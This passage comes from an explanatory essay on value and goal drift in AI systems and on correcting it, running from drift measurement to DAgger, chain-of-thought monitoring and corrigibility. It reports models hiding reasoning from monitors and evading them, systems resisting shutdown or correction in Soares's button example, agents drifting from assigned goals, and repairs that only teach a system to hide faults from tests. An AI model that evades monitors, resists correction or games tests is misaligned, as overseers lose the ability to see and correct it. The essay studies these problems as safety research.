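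The next experiments used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. PPO learns a reward model from the pairs and uses a KL penalty. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the answers directly, relative to the fine-tuned model. SIMPO also adjusts them directly, but without comparing them to the fine-tuned model. These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of pairs.

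| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| DPO | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| SIMPO | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as "minimal to no value drift", which seems too strong for climate change. They say the effects are mostly smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style or tone.

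To test it, they had another model write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and rewarded one side. PPO still changed the smaller Llama's support for immigration by no more than 0.02, probably because the penalty kept it close to the fine-tuned model. A weaker penalty allowed more drift. DPO increased support by 0.53 when support was the preferred stance, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when opposition was preferred. SIMPO increased support by 0.15. Later training can therefore override values learned by imitation if the contrast between answers is strong enough and the method allows it. The study doesn't cover values acquired before fine-tuning, or long reward training on tasks with automatic checks.

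### Measuring a change in disposition

A drift score means little unless its user knows how much the score varies when nothing has changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measures a model's disposition, meaning its stable behavioral tendencies. One set of questions tests for self-interest, for example by checking whether the model declines resources or access its task doesn't need. A second set tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third tests whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two sets have 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question. A separate model classifies the answers.

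To calibrate the test, Kaplan had every version of each model answer every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the measured difference averaged 0.6 percentage points across 40 versions, though for a single version it was typically about 3 points in either direction. Most of this noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

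The smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a chance error in the result. The smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. Many published rates of misaligned answers are below 1%, and distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

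Kaplan then caused drift deliberately by fine-tuning both models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that gave subtly harmful advice. The baseline for each was the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice, because even harmless fine-tuning can change behaviour. The table shows the change in the share of unselfish answers, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
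|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning phase) | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice appeared unchanged when its reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the same model gave far more selfish answers, and it gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions instead of 2%.

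Another experiment limited how much the 75% model could reason before answering. Self-interest drift was 20.9 points with no reasoning, 4.7 after 256 tokens, 1.7 after 1,024 and 4.4 after 4,096. A few sentences of reasoning, often unfinished, hid most of the drift. Kaplan measured the 75% model without reasoning in three separate experiments and got 30, 21 and 23 points, so the evidence that the model drifted is stronger than the evidence for any exact amount.

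The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so it did not appear to be hiding bad intentions. Real reasoning reduced drift from 23 points to 5, while replacing it with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence reduced drift only to about 15. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Another possible explanation, compatible with this one, is that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to influence its answers again.

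Kaplan treats the answers without reasoning as the better guide to what the model learned, and readings of its internal activations support this. The reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way toward the fully harmful model's. But fine-tuning on correct advice had already moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful content later did, without making the model more selfish. People also have impulses they reject after a moment's thought, and we don't usually regard those impulses as their real values. Which answers reflect the model's real values matters less for safety, because an operator who turns off reasoning to save money would get the selfish answers either way.

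The results cover two small models and, in most cases, one training run for each share of harmful data. A single total score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, the total score across seven dispositions barely changed, even though self-interest fell by about 18 points.

### Agents that lose sight of an assigned goal

A language model agent's goal can drift over a long task without any change to the model's weights. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, placed agents in a simulated investment firm and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Over 30 trading periods, news articles and emails pressed the agents towards the other goal but never ordered them to change. The drift score was the share of the budget that an agent invested according to its goal in a baseline run without pressure, minus the share under pressure. An agent whose share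 fell from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

Four agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when briefly instructed to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when briefly instructed to minimise emissions. Telling them that the assigned goal was their only goal reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues also found signs that agents increasingly copied patterns in their own history as it grew longer.

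Newer models drift much less under the same pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then gave these models the history of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Many inherited its drift. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the history included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

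The score in these tests depends on the whole portfolio, including shares the previous agent bought. When all the money is invested, the score is the fraction held in the wrong shares. Many agents in the harder version identified the correct goal and spent new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old shares. That looks more like poor execution than changed values, though the instructions did require them to use the entire budget. Stating that requirement more clearly eliminated the drift in GPT-5-mini.

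Goal drift might sometimes show that a model's values have held. Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, assigning them the goal of putting insured patients first and pressuring them to treat the sickest first instead. An agent that gave in would score as drifting, although it might be returning to what it learned from human writing. The larger drift away from profit in the earlier study may have a similar cause. These scores measure how well an agent keeps to an instruction, which is important but different from how stable its values are.

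### What holds values in place

A model can also inherit values from its training data. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that today's models may shape the behaviour of much more capable successors by default. Developers often train new models on old models' successful answers and reasoning traces. Developers choose this data for the ability it shows, but the traces may also carry the old models' values.

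In one experiment that Forethought describes, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks. They kept only the chains of thought that did not end in cheating, removed the instruction, and trained a second model on the result. The second model still acquired a tendency to cheat, plausibly because the first model had considered cheating in those chains of thought. In another experiment, a student model trained on answers that expressed a liking for something picked up that liking, even after other models had tried to filter it out. A model may also learn how "Claude" or "ChatGPT" behaves from what people write about them online, although later training probably weakens this effect.

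People also make a model's behaviour harder to change. A company that rewrites its model's rules needs agreement from many teams and risks introducing unknown faults. Users get attached to familiar behaviour, as OpenAI found when it tried to retire GPT-4o, and other companies build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. Public expectations can help too, for instance by discouraging a company from giving up political impartiality.

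Inertia preserves good and bad values alike. If the hospital trained its next reminder system on this one's traces, the new system might inherit a faulty idea of manipulation, and comparing the two versions would show no drift. Forethought thinks that developers can change specific, noticeable behaviours fairly easily with new training data, but that broad attitudes may be much harder to change. It recommends preparing alternative rules and training data for behaviour that may need to change quickly.

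### What questionnaires and stance scores can show

A stance score records the position a model takes, not its reasons. Bhatia and colleagues point out that opposing an immigration policy on economic grounds and opposing it on cultural grounds count as the same stance. A model could switch from one reason to the other with no measured drift. Averages can also hide changes in position. If a model becomes more favourable to refugees and equally less favourable to foreign workers, its average score can stay the same.

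Asking a model to describe its own values is not a reliable way to measure drift because, as Kaplan notes, the weights that may have changed also produce the description. In the salience study, models' ratings of what is important matched their own summaries poorly. Questions about specific situations are better, but they still record only what a model says it would do. Two AI judges also rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like tests, and the average was 6 out of 7. Measured drift was no lower on the questions that looked most like tests, but Kaplan did not test a model that deliberately hides drift.

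Measuring drift depends as much on the choice of cases as on the scoring. Systems H and R agreed about all 1,000 incident reviews, so if training turned H into R, a questionnaire based on those reviews would detect no drift. A test for changes in how a system applies its values therefore needs to include emergencies, harmless breaches and other borderline cases.

Such cases often have no agreed answer, but we can still test for change by comparing the system's new answers with its earlier ones, given a good estimate of the noise. A biased judge is acceptable if its bias is the same both times. If the reminder system's verdict on the widower's message changes between January and June, asking the question repeatedly can show that the change is more than noise. The score can't show whether the new verdict is drift or an improvement, because that requires a judgment about manipulation itself.

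## Correction and oversight from outside

Suppose the hospital asks its reminder system to check whether the message about the widower's wife was manipulative. The system counts a message as manipulative only if it deceives. It finds nothing false in the message, so it reports no problem. The system used the same standard in its original decision, so its check would find no problem even if the standard were wrong.

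Self-checking can still catch slips, such as a misread date or a contradiction of an earlier message. It might even reveal that the system's definition of manipulation conflicts with some of its verdicts. But the system would use its existing standards of importance and correctness to decide which to revise. Asking ten copies of the system to check adds little, because they have the same weights and would mostly overlook the same things.

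A system cannot confirm that its standards are right by applying those same standards, so it needs external correction, meaning any signal from outside that can change its behaviour when its standards go wrong. People can correct what it does, answer its questions or examine its reasoning, but only if the system lets them.

### Labels on the learner's own situations

A learner driver who has never seen anyone steer back from the edge of the road needs an instructor beside her when she drifts there. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation).

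1. The demonstrator does the task, and training produces a first imitator from the record.
2. The imitator does the task, and the program records every situation it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The demonstrator labels each of these situations with what she would have done there.
4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new imitator on everything.
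5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the imitator that does best in a final test.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can also take some of the actions herself. This helps because a poor imitator spends much of its time in situations that a better one would never reach, and labels for those situations are mostly wasted.

Plain imitation has a worst case in which the loss grows with the square of the task's length. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds at least one of the imitators, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

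$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

As before, $J$ is expected total cost, $T$ is the number of steps, and $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The new term $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy across all the situations the successive imitators reached. The last term does not grow with $T$. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $uT$, assuming unlimited runs in each round.

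The loss now grows in proportion to the task's length, provided mistakes can be undone. If even the demonstrator couldn't recover from them, $u$ could be nearly as large as $T$, and the bound would be no better than before. The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ may also be higher than the $\varepsilon$ of plain imitation, because one policy must handle a wider range of situations.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space. The plain imitator kept falling off, and extra laps of ordinary demonstration did not help because they were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. The imitator trained with DAgger had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching them. Imitators trained with DAgger also got stuck, but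 they received labels for those situations and learned to get out of them.

The method also works for language models. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small student models to fix software bugs, with a larger model as the teacher. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was chosen at random to act, and the student's share of turns grew during training. The teacher supplied a label at every turn, including those where the student acted. On a standard test, the 4-billion-parameter student fixed 27.3% of the bugs and the 8-billion-parameter student 29.8%, beating the best competing method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. On 100 tasks held back from the training collection, the leads were only one and three tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

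DAgger could help with values because the labels come from cases the system meets in use. The 1,000 incident reviews could not distinguish a concern for harm from a concern for rules. A system trained on them would sooner or later meet the case of the nurse with the adrenaline, and a reviewer's label on that case would distinguish the two. But labelling every case takes a lot of time. If the reminder system drafted 10,000 messages a day and a doctor spent one minute on each, she would need about 167 hours a day.

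### Asking when unsure

The learner needs less supervision if it asks for help only when it is unsure. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that never stops learning from the demonstrator but asks her less and less often. Unlike DAgger, which assumes that the learner can start over after each run, their imitator is designed for work that cannot be restarted. A company that offends a client, for example, cannot start that relationship over.

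1. The learner has a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability to every action and has a weight, which rises when the model predicts her choices well.
2. The learner ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
3. For each action, the learner takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
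4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to choose instead.
5. Her choice updates the weights.

The probability of asking is therefore

$$\theta=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi'}\pi'(a),$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the remaining models. Suppose two models remain. One gives actions $a$ and $b$ probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest values are 0.4 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$, so the learner acts by itself with probability 0.7 and asks with probability 0.3. If the first model is right, the two start with equal weight and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the second would typically drop out after about 25 answers, or roughly 80 steps. The learner would then act alone.

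Taking the lowest probability makes the learner cautious about the right things. If even one remaining model gives zero probability to the doctor deleting a patient's record, the learner never deletes one unless she tells it to. This is why, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues propose the querying imitator as the starting point for penalised reward training. As long as the correct model is still on the list, programs that switch to seeking reward after the ten-millionth patient can then only add to the disagreement and cause more questions.

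Write $w$ for the weight that the correct model starts with. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves several guarantees:

- The correct model stays on the list forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.
- Questions become rarer over time, although they may never stop altogether.
- If the correct model stays on the list, the learner's behaviour approaches the demonstrator's. Over $t$ steps, the KL divergence from learner to demonstrator grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average per step falls towards zero.
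- Anything that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the learner in charge.

The divergence here is measured in the same direction as the penalty in reward training. The guarantees about the divergence and about unlikely events also require that an action's effects do not depend on who chose it.

The numbers in the theorems are far too weak to be useful in practice. With $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of possible actions, the limit on questions is

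$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

For ten actions, $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, the right-hand side is about 24 quadrillion, so the theorem would allow a question at every step for that many steps.

The results were much better in a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the learner starts with about half a million possible models of how she decides. A client leaves once the evidence is 100 to 1 that the recommendations do not match his tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the learner asked a question in about 4% of those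 steps.

The simulation favoured the method because the correct model was one of the half million. The theorems also require the correct model to be included, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic because no computational model of a person is exactly right. To choose $\alpha$ well, developers must also estimate how much weight the correct model starts with. The general method needs far too much computation for anyone to test it on a serious task yet. Simpler related methods, such as deferring to a person when several trained imitators disagree, have worked in experiments on tasks that can be restarted.

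The need for a correct model on the list is a particular problem for values. Suppose that in every model on the reminder system's list, manipulation requires deceit. All the models would then rate the message about the widower's wife as acceptable, and without disagreement among them, the system would be very unlikely to ask about it. The system asks only about uncertainty that its models can represent. Even when it detects that uncertainty, it may have no time to ask or no way to word the question neutrally.

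### Grading the steps

People can also examine how a system reached its decision, even when the system was confident. In training, they can grade each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which grading each step produced better results in mathematics than grading answers alone.

Step grading looks promising for values because it can reward the right consideration even when that consideration does not change the verdict. If the reminder system's reasoning mentions that no daughter could test hundreds of drafts, a grader can mark that step as important. But if the reasoning leaves that step out, a grader who reads only the steps on the page may not notice. The grader also has to judge each step before knowing where it leads.

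An October 2026 experiment with language model agents, Zhao and Yu's *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, shows how this can go wrong. They studied a training method in which a student model does a task and a stronger teacher model scores every token the student writes. The usual explanation for poor results is that the student's mistakes take it into situations the teacher can't handle. Zhao and Yu tested this by letting the teacher take over where the two models disagreed most. The teacher finished the task more often than the student had in all three test environments, including simulated science experiments, where it finished 27.5% of the time and the student 18.6%.

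The teacher could handle those situations itself but was bad at scoring a student's actions in them. Taking one more look around is reasonable at any single step, so the teacher's scores allowed it, but a student that keeps doing it runs out of turns. Students trained on these scores ran out of turns in about a third of their episodes in two of the three environments and in more than half in the other.

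When Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful continuations, the teacher lowered its probabilities for the student's hesitant words by two to three times as much as for the rest of the student's thinking. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing the continuation. Students trained by this copy beat the best of three competing methods by an average of 12.8 percentage points. The models are fairly small, and the teacher's scores are probabilities rather than considered grades, so human graders might do better.

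A human grader could make a similar mistake with the widower if she compared each week's reminder only with the previous week's. She might then approve a series of small changes that she would have rejected as a whole.

### Reading chains of thought

Reading a chain of thought while a system is in use may reveal a problem before the system acts on it. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of chains of thought would probably have caught the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, if it had been running at the time. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that this kind of monitoring depends on:

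- The model must need a chain of thought for complex reasoning.
- The text must be in readable human language.
- It must be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.
- The monitor must notice harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
- The text must reveal something that the model's actions alone do not.

Young tested the third condition on 12 models with public weights. He added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a remark favouring one of the answers, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. A faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Depending on the model, it did so in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. The rate was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. In earlier work with the same kinds of hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25%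 of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

The percentages are uncertain, because different ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who reads only the final answers would miss most of these mentions.

The first condition may be weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, says that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded monitoring in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. Davies and Bearman note that Astra can also do many more tasks without a chain of thought. They report similar concerns at Anthropic and at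 Google DeepMind, which described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models but said that its chain of thought was still legible and informative.

OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags relied partly on chains of thought, a model that revealed less in them would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely only on its chain of thought.

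Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by an unusual design in Astra, called a looped transformer, mainly because other companies might copy it and take it further. They fear that models could eventually reason in steps no person can read. According to Davies and Bearman, the design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not fully confirmed that Astra uses it. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to chains of thought and relevant details of a model's design. They found that each of their five recommended measures had been disclosed by at least one leading developer, but none of the three companies they examined had disclosed all five.

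Step grading and monitoring can also interfere with each other. Davies and Bearman warn that a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down rather than to stop having them. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence when developers have not trained the model to make it look good. The hospital may have to choose between grading the system's written reasoning to improve it and leaving it ungraded so that it can reveal problems.

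### Corrigibility

All these methods assume that the system will accept the correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *Corrigibility* (2015) why a capable system might not. A system that expects its developers to replace its goal can predict that the original goal will be achieved less fully. It then has a reason to prevent the change, even if nobody gave it a desire for self-preservation.

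Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it. According to Soares and colleagues, a corrigible system must let its programmers shut it down, avoid deceiving or manipulating them, repair its safety measures or report that they are broken, and preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it builds.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a simple case with a shutdown button. The system should pursue its normal goal, $U_N$, until someone presses the button, and then pursue a second goal, $U_S$, which is to shut down safely. If the system expected 10 points from normal work and 1 point from shutting down, it would try to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down were worth 20 points, it would try to get them to press it.

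One proposed solution, called utility indifference, adds a payment that makes the two outcomes equally good:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+\theta & \text{if somebody presses it,}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is now the difference between what the system expects in the two cases. In the first example $\theta$ is 9, so the system expects 10 points either way and has no reason to interfere with the button.

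The system also has no reason to maintain the button, because a working button has no value to it. If the wire came loose and repairing it meant losing 0.1 points, the system would leave it. For the same reason, it might build a helper without a shutdown button if doing so gained it slightly more points. Soares and colleagues conclude that none of the proposals they considered meets all their requirements, even in this very simple setting.

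Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, proposes a system that tries to do what its overseer would want, rather than one with a fixed goal and a shutdown button. Most overseers want to stay informed, keep control and find out about mistakes, so a system that served them well would help them do so. Christiano argues that such a system need not be perfect at the start, because if it is corrigible enough, it will help people find and repair its faults, including faults in its corrigibility. He describes this as a broad basin of attraction around acceptable outcomes.

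A simple model shows what the claim requires. Let $d_n$ be the system's distance from full corrigibility after $n$ rounds of correction, and suppose each round removes half of what remains. A system that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.006 after five rounds. But suppose 0.05 of the original distance comes from faults that neither the system nor its overseers recognise as faults. Then

$$d_n=0.05+0.15\times\Big(\frac12\Big)^n,$$

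and no number of rounds brings it below 0.05. Christiano's argument works for faults that someone can notice and wants to fix. The reminder system might report every broken button and every wrong dose, and still never mention the message to the widower, because it sees nothing there to report.

Some people make a similar argument about systems that learn human values. A system could start out believing that it should act on human values and that it doesn't fully know what they are. It would then use new evidence to improve its understanding, and a language model already knows enough about people to start close to the truth. Critics reply that the system also needs criteria for what counts as evidence about values, and that flaws in those criteria could make its understanding worse as it learns more. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversed values supports the critics to some extent.

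In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues more basically that deference conflicts with the planning that makes a system useful, since a system can't achieve most goals after someone switches it off. Training might therefore teach planning thoroughly but deference only superficially. The concern is greatest for systems with a strong long-term goal. It applies less clearly to a model that imitates people, many of whom accept being overruled at work, though long reward training could make the model more like those systems.

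### Faults that every round of fixing misses

Developers usually test a system, fix what they find and test it again, often over many versions. According to Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's Alignment Drift Hypothesis, repeated fixes can leave behind the faults that detection misses.

Suppose a system has 100 faults. Each round of testing has a 50% chance of finding each of 80 ordinary faults, but only a 1% chance of finding each of the other 20. The developers repair every fault they find.

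| | Ordinary faults left | Hard-to-find faults left | Faults the next test would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 40.2 |
| After five rounds | 2.5 | 19.0 | 1.4 |

About 78% of the system's faults are gone. But the number that a test finds has fallen by 96%, so the developers will probably think the system has improved more than it has. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining faults are ones that the tests hardly ever find.

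The problem gets worse if the system keeps changing. If each new version added eight ordinary faults and two hard-to-find ones, then after 50 more rounds the system would have about eight ordinary faults and 90 hard-to-find ones. In the later versions, the tests would find about nine faults each round, so a chart of the results would look stable while the total number of faults in the system kept rising.

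This example assumes that a repair removes only the fault that someone found, and the hypothesis depends mainly on that assumption. Faults often share a cause, and a repair that reached the cause could remove faults that nobody had found. If each of the first five rounds also removed 20% of the hard-to-find faults, fewer than seven of the original 20 would be left. But some repairs only teach the system not to show the fault in tests, which turns an ordinary fault into a hard-to-find one.

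Developers can get some evidence about which kind of repair they are making by holding back one set of tests and never using it to guide repairs. If the system improves only on the tests used for repairs, the repairs are probably too narrow. This method works only for faults that the held-back tests can detect. Extended reasoning hid most of the selfishness in one of Kaplan's models, so tests that always allowed such reasoning would have missed most of it, even if the developers had held those tests back.

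### When the correctors are wrong

Most methods of correction treat the corrector's answer as right. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticizes DAgger for treating its teacher as fully reliable and requiring a label at every step, even though many actions turn out to be right or wrong only later. The querying imitator has the same limitation, because its guarantees keep it close to the demonstrator whatever her standards are.

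Consistent errors in labels do the most harm. If a doctor approves every accurate message that exploits grief, because she has never thought of that as manipulation, more of her labels will only reinforce the same mistake in the system.

Correctors may also be unable to judge the work. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked language models to analyse code for security weaknesses. A jury of three other models then judged the analyses using the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, which is far more help than a monitor would normally get.

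The jury still did badly. On one model's 59 analyses, it agreed with a human reviewer 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have agreed 53% of the time. Across three models, it caught only four of the 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, it accepted an argument that a certain character in the text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The argument sounded technical but was wrong, because all the functions involved stop at that character. When the researchers gave the jury stricter instructions, it labelled almost no analyses "correct".

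A human expert with the same information agreed with the original reviewer considerably more than the jury did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert and the reviewer scored 0.56, while the jury scored about 0.15 with either of them. The task was hard for people too, since 0.56 is only moderate agreement even though both people had a reference answer, which a moral question does not have.

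An outside check is most useful when its errors differ from the system's. Suppose the reminder system overlooks 10% of manipulative messages and a reviewer overlooks 20%. If their errors are unrelated, only 2% get past both. If the reviewer overlooks everything the system overlooks, 10% still get past both, so her review adds no protection.

A second language model trained on much the same text may be close to the worse case, and so may a committee that gets all its information from the system. The hospital could get more independent checks by having people choose which messages to review, read the original drafts and speak to patients. It could also tell the widower how the system chose its words and ask whether he minds. His answer would be valuable because he has information about his grief that the system and the committee lack, although two years of carefully chosen messages may have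 influenced him too.
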